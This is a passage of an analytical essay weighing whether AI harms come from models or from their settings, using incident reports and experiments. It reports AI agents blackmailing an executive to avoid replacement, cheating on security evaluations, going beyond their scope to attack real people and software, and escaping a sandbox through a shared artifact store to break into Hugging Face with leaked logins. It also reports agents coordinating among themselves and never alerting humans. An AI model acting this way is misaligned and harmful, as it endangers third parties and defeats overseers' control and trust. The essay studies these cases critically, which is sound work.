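| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
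| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road.

Uber added the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to soften a collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

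That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous October. The company could review operators' behavior but rarely did.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing causes, which it attributed to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to deal with automation complacency (the loss of attention in people who monitor a mostly reliable machine). It cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors. The NTSB's six recommendations all concern safety management or government oversight rather than better recognition of pedestrians, although Uber had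 already changed its software by then.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If both are right, either the new software or an attentive operator would probably have been enough, so the comparison doesn't support one view over the other. However, the claim about the software comes from Uber itself.

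The substitution test counts against the software as a driver, since an attentive person would probably have done better. Uber knew that the software was unfinished, which is why it employed operators. The test is harder to apply to the operator. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Other people alone in the car, on a circuit that Uber's vehicles had driven about 50,000 times, would often have let their attention drift too, but it is less clear that many would have watched television. Video of Uber's other operators might have settled this by showing how often they looked away.

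### Macrae's five domains

The crash also became the basis for a general theory in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022). Macrae collected 48 reports on the crash, including official investigation material, company documents and in-depth journalism. He analysed them using constant comparative analysis, a social science method for building theories from texts. The researcher labels every relevant passage, compares the labels and merges them into broader concepts, then returns to the texts until the concepts account for all the main patterns.

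Macrae arrived at five domains of risk. Facts from the crash can illustrate each of them.

| Domain | Roughly what it concerns | Illustration from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How people and machines depend on one another | The software relied on the operator in an emergency but did not alert her when it began |
| Organisational | How the company runs the work | Uber had no dedicated safety manager and put one operator in each car |
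| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | The software discarded Herzberg's movements when it reclassified her |
| Epistemic | What people know or wrongly assume | Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests |
| Cultural | What people value and feel able to say | Some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible |

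Only one of the five domains is technological, but this proportion does not measure technology's share of the risk. The number of domains depends on how finely a researcher divides the subject, and it does not show how much harm a change in each domain would prevent. The 48 reports also describe a single crash, and many of them draw on the same investigation, so they are not 48 independent observations.

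Macrae deliberately did his coding with existing accident theories in mind, including Perrow's and Vaughan's. This is a reasonable way to extend those theories but a poor way to test them. The epistemic domain may still help people investigate failures of AI agents, because it gives them a place to record that a company never measured how its model behaves.

### Amazon and Kiro

In these three cases people had specified the software's methods fairly narrowly. A recent dispute at Amazon concerns an agent with more freedom. In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, use to track their spending. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters on 20 February 2026, after the Financial Times had reported it. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times report, four people familiar with the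 matter described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had given a role the wrong permissions and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

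The two accounts of the December outage differ more about how to describe it than about what happened. Amazon's rebuttal does not deny that Kiro made the changes. The Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, a criticism of people. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another entry with AI-generated text, attributes the outage to a malfunction and calls Kiro's changes unauthorised. But if the role's permissions were too broad, the access system did authorise the changes, whatever the engineers intended.

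Amazon told the Financial Times that the outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It argued that a person could have caused the same outage, but that isn't enough under the substitution test, which depends on whether a competent person probably would have. Gizmodo correctly replied that an AI agent made the error, even if a person could have, but a single event doesn't show how often either would make it. An engineer who thought the environment was a disposable copy might well have deleted it and started again, while one who knew that customers were using it would probably have looked for a less drastic repair. Neither side has publicly said what Kiro's instructions were or what it could see, so the test is inconclusive.

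Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which would catch a careless engineer as well as a careless agent.

The evidence is also much weaker than in the official investigations. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, which gives it a reason to blame the user. A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's shopping site. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that according to CNBC someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated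 to AI. That is hard to accept, because nobody could explain the engineer's mistake without mentioning the tool's advice. The substitution test favors Amazon's account more, because a colleague who relied on the same outdated page might have given the same advice.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

Robodebt applied a formula, and Knight's router followed its code. Uber's software had only to recognise objects and steer or brake along a mapped route. None of these systems could look for another way to reach a goal when something stopped it. The errors on Knight's early-morning orders produced only emails, whereas an agent with the same job might have tried to place the orders another way.

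The separate-category view is about systems that choose their own means, so its defenders also expect the failure of a debt formula to come from the people who designed and ran it. Since both views predict what investigators found in the three cases, the findings don't support one view over the other.

The findings about people apply more readily to agents. Knight's staff overlooked 97 emails, Australian officials kept using a method that tribunals had rejected, and Uber halved the number of people watching the road. None of this happened because the software was simple, and companies that use agents employ people under much the same pressures. The same remedies are less certain to work. An automatic limit on Knight's trading would have stopped the router whatever the fault was. It would also stop an agent if the agent could not raise the limit or trade through another account, a condition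 Knight's engineers did not have to worry about.

Investigators may also find the kinds of causes that their training or legal powers lead them to look for. The SEC brought its case under a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, so it had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate. APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator, says the Royal Commission focused on who in government set up Robodebt, and how and why they did it, which are questions about people. The NTSB can address its safety recommendations only to people and organisations. None of these bodies would have had an obvious remedy to propose if a program's own tendencies had been the main cause.

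However, the investigators also examined the software. The SEC explained why Power Peg kept trading, and the NTSB traced what Uber's software did in the seconds before the crash, to a tenth of a second. The NTSB also named one operator's inattention as the probable cause, which it is unlikely to have done if it had been determined to blame the organisation. Holmes, whose preface appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public. Some causal claims also hold regardless of who makes them. For example, a second technician who compared Knight's eight servers would have found the missing code.

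Training probably has more effect on how investigators label a cause. The SEC noted that Knight had no system for comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and called this a missing control. A software engineer might call the same omission a defect in the router. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same case file to several teams, some trained in safety management and others in software testing, and comparing the causes and repairs each team proposes.

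Investigating an AI agent's failure would require repeated runs of the same model, which these earlier investigators did not need. Uber played back its sensor data for the NTSB, which could then see how each classification led to the next action. An agent's logs show which commands it issued, but only repeated runs could show an investigator how likely it was to issue them.

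## Experiments that change the model or the setting

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can change either the software or one feature of its setting, hold everything else constant, and repeat the test many times. Few published experiments on AI do this cleanly. Some of the cleanest test pricing programs, because economists can simulate the whole market as well as the sellers.

### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

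Suppose two shops sell similar goods. Each earns $10 a day if both charge a high price and $5 if both charge the competitive price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $15 that day. Sellers collude when they keep prices high by punishing whoever undercuts, and competition authorities usually look for an agreement to do so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs would collude without an agreement.

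Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the prices that all the sellers charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry, called Q, estimates the total profit that will follow from that choice, with later profit counting for less. After each round the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

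new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives the next round's profit relative to this round's. The main experiments used a δ of 0.95. The program starts by choosing prices mostly at random and gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest entry. No part of the program refers to an agreement, a punishment or the rival's profit.

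The invented shops show how such a program can come to avoid undercutting. If a shop undercuts and its rival then charges the competitive price for two days, the shop earns $15, $5 and $5 instead of $10 a day. With a δ of 0.95, those three days are worth $24.26, compared with $28.53 for three days at the high price, so undercutting loses money. If the punishment lasted only one day, undercutting would gain about 25 cents. The entry for undercutting therefore falls only once the rival's program, which is learning at the same time, has learned to punish for long enough.

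Calvano and colleagues found that the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. In the main experiment, two sellers gained about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. High prices alone might have meant that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and then both prices gradually climbed back, as one would expect if punishment was keeping them high.

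The same program did less harm in a more competitive setting. The share of the cartel's extra profit fell to about 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. This matches the component view's prediction that rates of harm depend heavily on the setting, though more than half the harm remained with twice as many sellers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) made the opposite change, keeping the market the same and altering the program. A standard Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. When the program could also calculate what every other price would have earned that round and update those estimates too, prices ended up close to the competitive level. This supports the separate-category view's prediction that different systems behave very differently in the same setting. But sellers choose their own software and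 have little reason to replace a program that keeps prices high. In a real market, the incentives in the setting would therefore help to decide which program is used.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real shops. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a shop that changed its prices once a day would wait centuries unless it first trained the program in a simulation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in how the stations set prices. In a later article for competition lawyers, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still difficult to assess.

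### The wording of a pricing agent's instructions

Language models don't need the long training, because they already contain a good deal of information about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 agents into a simulated market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent received past prices and profits and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

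They compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they warned the agent against doing anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they suggested trying aggressive options and said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but considerably further with the first. Agents with the first version also wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars.

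An owner might consider these instructions interchangeable, so the difference is good evidence that small features of a setting can change how much harm an agent does. Prices stayed high under both versions, which fits the separate-category view, but the support would be stronger if one version had described a well-run setting. Both asked for as much long-run profit as possible and neither ruled out collusion, so we can't tell from this experiment what the same agents would do for an owner who had forbidden it.

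Agents can also harm customers without matching each other's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided several product markets between them, each specialising, although they could not communicate directly. It also describes a study by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants at the shoppers' expense. This harm depends on both the assistants' biases and the market incentive to exploit them.

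### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known experiment on how language-model agents treat people. The models it tested are now old, but few later studies have separated the parts of a setting as carefully.

In its main scenario, a model handles email for an invented company and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The messages show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon with one that has different goals, and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him.

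Sixteen models from several developers went through the scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, while a few models hardly ever did. The separate-category view predicts such a large spread between models in the same setting.

The researchers then varied the two pressures in the scenario: the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and the threat that the model would be replaced. Either pressure alone led some models to behave harmfully. When the researchers removed both, no model misbehaved, which is what the component view predicts for a well-run setting. Adding explicit rules, such as one against using people's private affairs as leverage, made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it, so written rules were a weaker safeguard than removing both pressures.

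We can't tell from this how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, because the researchers placed the secret and the threat side by side and left few other ways to prevent the replacement. Some models may also have treated the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't establish that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because the model produced these statements itself, and something else in a run might have affected both the statement and the blackmail.

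A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers had reported striking conversations with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, until a review of the films found that he was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming AI also risk relying too much on anecdotes, using too little theory, and too readily seeing human traits in whatever the subject does.

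The criticism applies only partly to *Agentic Misalignment*. The study had a control condition, which the chimpanzee anecdotes lacked, and it counted behaviour over many runs. But its scenario reads like a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers might continue the plot without having any general tendency to protect itself. This is a serious objection for a company that wants to know what will happen in its own office. It matters less for comparing models, since all were given the same scenario.

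Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer resort to blackmail in this test. This fix changed only the model, and it worked, as the separate-category view predicts. It is less clear what was fixed. By 2026 the scenario was famous, so later models could have recognised it, and a model can learn not to blackmail executives while still misbehaving in other ways. In its own assessment in June 2026, Anthropic ranked Claude Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models on tests of behaviour, but noted that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

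### Incidents inside four AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for misbehaviour among agents doing real work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also gave METR unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored these models. The report documents 44 incidents of agents cheating or overreaching, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article by Secure AI Now.

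METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. The newsletter adds that METR would not have said the same six months earlier. This somewhat supports the prediction that harm doesn't fall as models improve, but companies were also giving agents more to do over those months.

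The 44 incidents are useful as examples, but they can't separate the model's effect from the setting's. Each company runs mostly its own models under its own monitoring, so comparing two companies changes both at once. The counts also don't measure how often incidents happen. If one company records 20 incidents and another records 4, the first might have worse models or five times as many agents at work. It might also be the safer company, with better monitoring that catches what the second misses.

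A search by Anthropic has the opposite problem, since it covered very many runs but found few incidents. Claude models had reached outside systems in four incidents during security tests, and Anthropic checked its records for more. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had told Claude that it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had left it connected. The search found such harm only where that mistake had been made, which favours the component view. But a model cannot break into anything on the internet without access to it, so the search provides little evidence about how Claude would have behaved if more of its tests had been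 connected.

### Five models on the same security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, comes closer to holding the setting fixed. In its security tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how often models went outside those limits or broke the rules without being prompted to.

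All five models in the study sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The highest of these three rates is less than twice the lowest, a much smaller gap than in the blackmail scenario. The models looked fairly similar on this measure, which slightly favours the component view.

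AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheated. This is a problem for the component view's prediction that better models will do less harm. AISI attributes the differences in cheating rates mainly to how developers trained each model. It warns that a more capable model could still do more damage at the same rate of cheating, because its attempts may succeed more often or be harder to detect.

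The figures are probably too low. AISI used another language model to read the records and flag cheating, and it treats the results as minimums because that monitor may have missed some cases. If the monitor missed more of one model's cheating than another's, the ranking could be wrong too. Asking the models would not have helped much, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

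In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model went further and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. It did no damage. The model might never have tried this if the task had been solvable, but a model that gave up easily wouldn't have tried it either.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

Within days AISI had a more serious case. It was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system.

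AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteers to accept the code, but he refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

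Almost all of the actions came from Mythos 5, but it also had more runs than any other model, so the table takes the number of runs into account. AISI reports the number of runs and actions, and the middle column follows from its statement that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
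| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The unequal numbers don't explain the gap. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such behaviour and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for nine or more of the ten runs would be less than 2%.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained effort. The mistakes in the setup may also have affected some models more than others. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the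 intended scope.

AISI blames both the agent and its own arrangements. It cites the agent's persistence and the difficulty of the task, and it acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that models with this kind of training needed the instruction. In its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident, OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The prompt didn't say how they were allowed to use the open internet.

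Narrower internet access would have prevented all 19 actions whichever model was running, which strongly supports the component view's advice about what to repair. AISI has since restricted access. But the setting doesn't necessarily explain the behaviour. Some Mythos 5 agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, and none of the 44 runs with the five other models produced anything similar.

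*Lessons from a Chimp* had asked for, among other things, evidence from outside contrived stories. Summerfield, who led that paper, had been a research director at AISI. The volunteer in this case was a real person, and AISI wrote that deception in pursuit of a goal had until recently been "largely theoretical". However, AISI could not tell when the agent was treating the project as real and when as part of the exercise.

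### Replaying one decision

In October, Anthropic and AISI published experiments on that question. Anthropic cut off the record of the July attack at a particular point and let several models continue from there. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

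This is probably the best-controlled comparison of models in the dispute. Mythos 5 attacked at least six times as often as any other model. Every model had the same task, tools and history, so differences in prompts or leftover messages can't account for the gap. A defender of the component view who predicts similar rates in a shared setting has to explain it.

The 83% figure is not Mythos 5's overall rate of attacking people, because Anthropic chose a run in which Mythos 5 had attacked and stopped it at a point from which an attack was possible. In the original test, most of its runs contained no unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 also wrote the history that the models received, and a model may be more inclined to continue a plan in its own style than one that another model left half finished. Researchers could check this by replaying histories written by each of the models and seeing whether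 each is most likely to continue its own.

(AISI had used a related method in April. It gave four Claude models the opening of an attempt to sabotage safety research, as if they had begun it themselves, and observed whether they continued.)

In its October experiment, AISI kept the same model, Mythos 5, and changed the information it received. AISI gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, like those that replace the full record on long tasks, and edited one part to add progressively clearer evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall.

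If a mistaken belief about the target had caused the July attack, correcting the belief should have reduced the attacks. AISI also asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful. It often answered that it would, and then went ahead. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded, against the evidence, that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Confusion should produce errors in both directions, so AISI describes this as motivated reasoning, in which the model starts from the conclusion that lets it continue the task and then argues for it. Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable models from the same company.

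These findings are difficult to reconcile with a strong component view. In Leveson's STPA, the natural remedy for a wrong process model is better feedback, but AISI supplied better feedback and nothing improved. The substitution test also counts against the model, since most professional security testers would stop if they learned that their target was a bystander. However, AISI changed only the information that Mythos 5 received. The model could still reach its target, and nobody intervened. A working barrier would have prevented the harm whatever the model concluded. OpenAI's comparison of its own model with and without production safeguards provides more direct evidence about the effect of barriers.

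### Two rankings of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also built a simulated test for unsanctioned attacks of this kind and ran it on three OpenAI models with their filters switched off. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people build on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

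If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48 each. Astra would then have attacked in 14 runs and Sol in 3. If the models were equally prone to attack, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so they very probably differ in this setting. The newest and most capable model did the most harm, which is the opposite of what the component view predicts for more capable models.

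However, part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill at completing attacks rather than more frequent attempts. AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that skill does not explain the whole gap. Counting each model's attempts and successes separately would show how much of the gap comes from skill.

OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office work, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for how often each model went beyond its authorised target.

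| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

In the invented example of the cautious and persistent models, one model was worse in both settings, and switching from percentage points to ratios made the interaction disappear. Here the order of the models reverses, so no change of scale can remove the interaction. If both rows are right, which model is safer depends on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it would be a mistake to treat a propensity measured in one test as a fixed trait of the model.

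But the two rows measure different things. Sol might often go beyond its target but rarely complete an attack, while Astra might go beyond its target only in AISI's unusual conditions. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its new model looking better than the old one, and it may have trained Astra on situations resembling its own tests. A fair comparison would run both models through both tests and score them by the same rule.

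Help Net Security reports that AISI also ran its test with revised instructions that restricted the permitted targets to listed local systems. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally, so unclear instructions probably account for some but not all of the original 29.2%. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

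The most informative detail is that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. On the component view, Astra asked first, as a careful employee would, and the failure was in the setting, which had no person to answer. On the separate-category view, a careful employee would not have attacked a stranger's software after such a reply. AISI could test both readings by repeating the runs with a person who reads each request and refuses it.

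## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in, read both ways

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Toner (2026) called it the first cyber attack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. It is one of the best-documented cases in this dispute because OpenAI published a long technical report and let three outside researchers read what the agents had written to themselves and to one another.

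### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It ran the tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet connection, but the agents could still fetch ordinary software from Artifactory, an internal store they all shared.

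Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, did most of the damage.

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried to break into Artifactory to reach online files it needed but could not open, and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking others to upload a missing protein file. Other agents found such notes, replied and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly because of what they had read on the board.

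A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. They used it so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI's staff took it offline, closed the holes they knew about and started a clean copy on 6 July. They resumed testing the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

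Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and knew that an AI system was responsible, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff discovered that one of their own models was responsible on 20 July, when an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's systems led them to a set of stolen Hugging Face passwords.

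### What OpenAI's staff knew

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a Princeton report, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take the component view of these events. They define "AI model hazards" as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which companies can be held accountable. They argue that OpenAI repeatedly saw the danger and carried on, and OpenAI's own report gives the dates.

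| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Staff rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |

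Nguyen and colleagues get some details wrong. Their entry for 27 June says that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on the board. Those figures are from 8–13 July and a later board, which agents set up after OpenAI had wiped the first, so nobody could have seen activity on that scale in June. They also count about nine weeks from the first warning to the day OpenAI "finally pulled the plug". That is right if the day is 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the research model, but staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests on 19 July. They also write that the tests "allowed" agents onto the open web, but OpenAI says the agents got there by defeating its controls.

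The main criticism still holds after these corrections, and one detail in OpenAI's report makes it more serious. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were not aware of the message board or of why it mattered, but its responders had identified the board on 27 June. That information did not reach the people who needed it before the tests resumed. Something similar happened at Knight Capital. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

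The tests themselves were also faulty. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. This is close to a natural experiment, since the models, tools and instructions were much the same and the task varied. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI gave them more time to reason. (ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30–40%. Both figures could be right if some of the "solutions" came from cheating.)

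Outside experts mostly blamed the sandbox. Casper told Scientific American that it appeared to be neither well sealed nor well monitored. Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have isolated the test completely, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details. OpenAI also had reason to expect such an incident. Toner writes that AI developers had long expected one, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy institute's analysis, cites media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to one.

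### What the agents knew

The best evidence about the agents' own part comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, about 94% of them never used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

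Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and one agent noted that it had permission to attack the target server but not Hugging Face. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the assignment.

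A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen logins. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). So the agents could apply ethical limits and even enforce them on one another, but the limits were strange, since one agent objected to emailing a researcher while another kept using stolen logins.

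None of the agents told a human. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some decided reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One said there was no user to notify, which is a fair criticism of the test. OpenAI could have given agents a simple way to report a broken task, although the agents didn't look for one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the case as a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task by unintended means. That description fits most of the behaviour, but some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent had most of its working time left when its peers urged it to end its run as an experiment. It agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were already poor. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have helped, since it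 would be shut down before it could benefit. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating spread from training in which agents worked together using an approved tool.

### Checking for a check that did not exist

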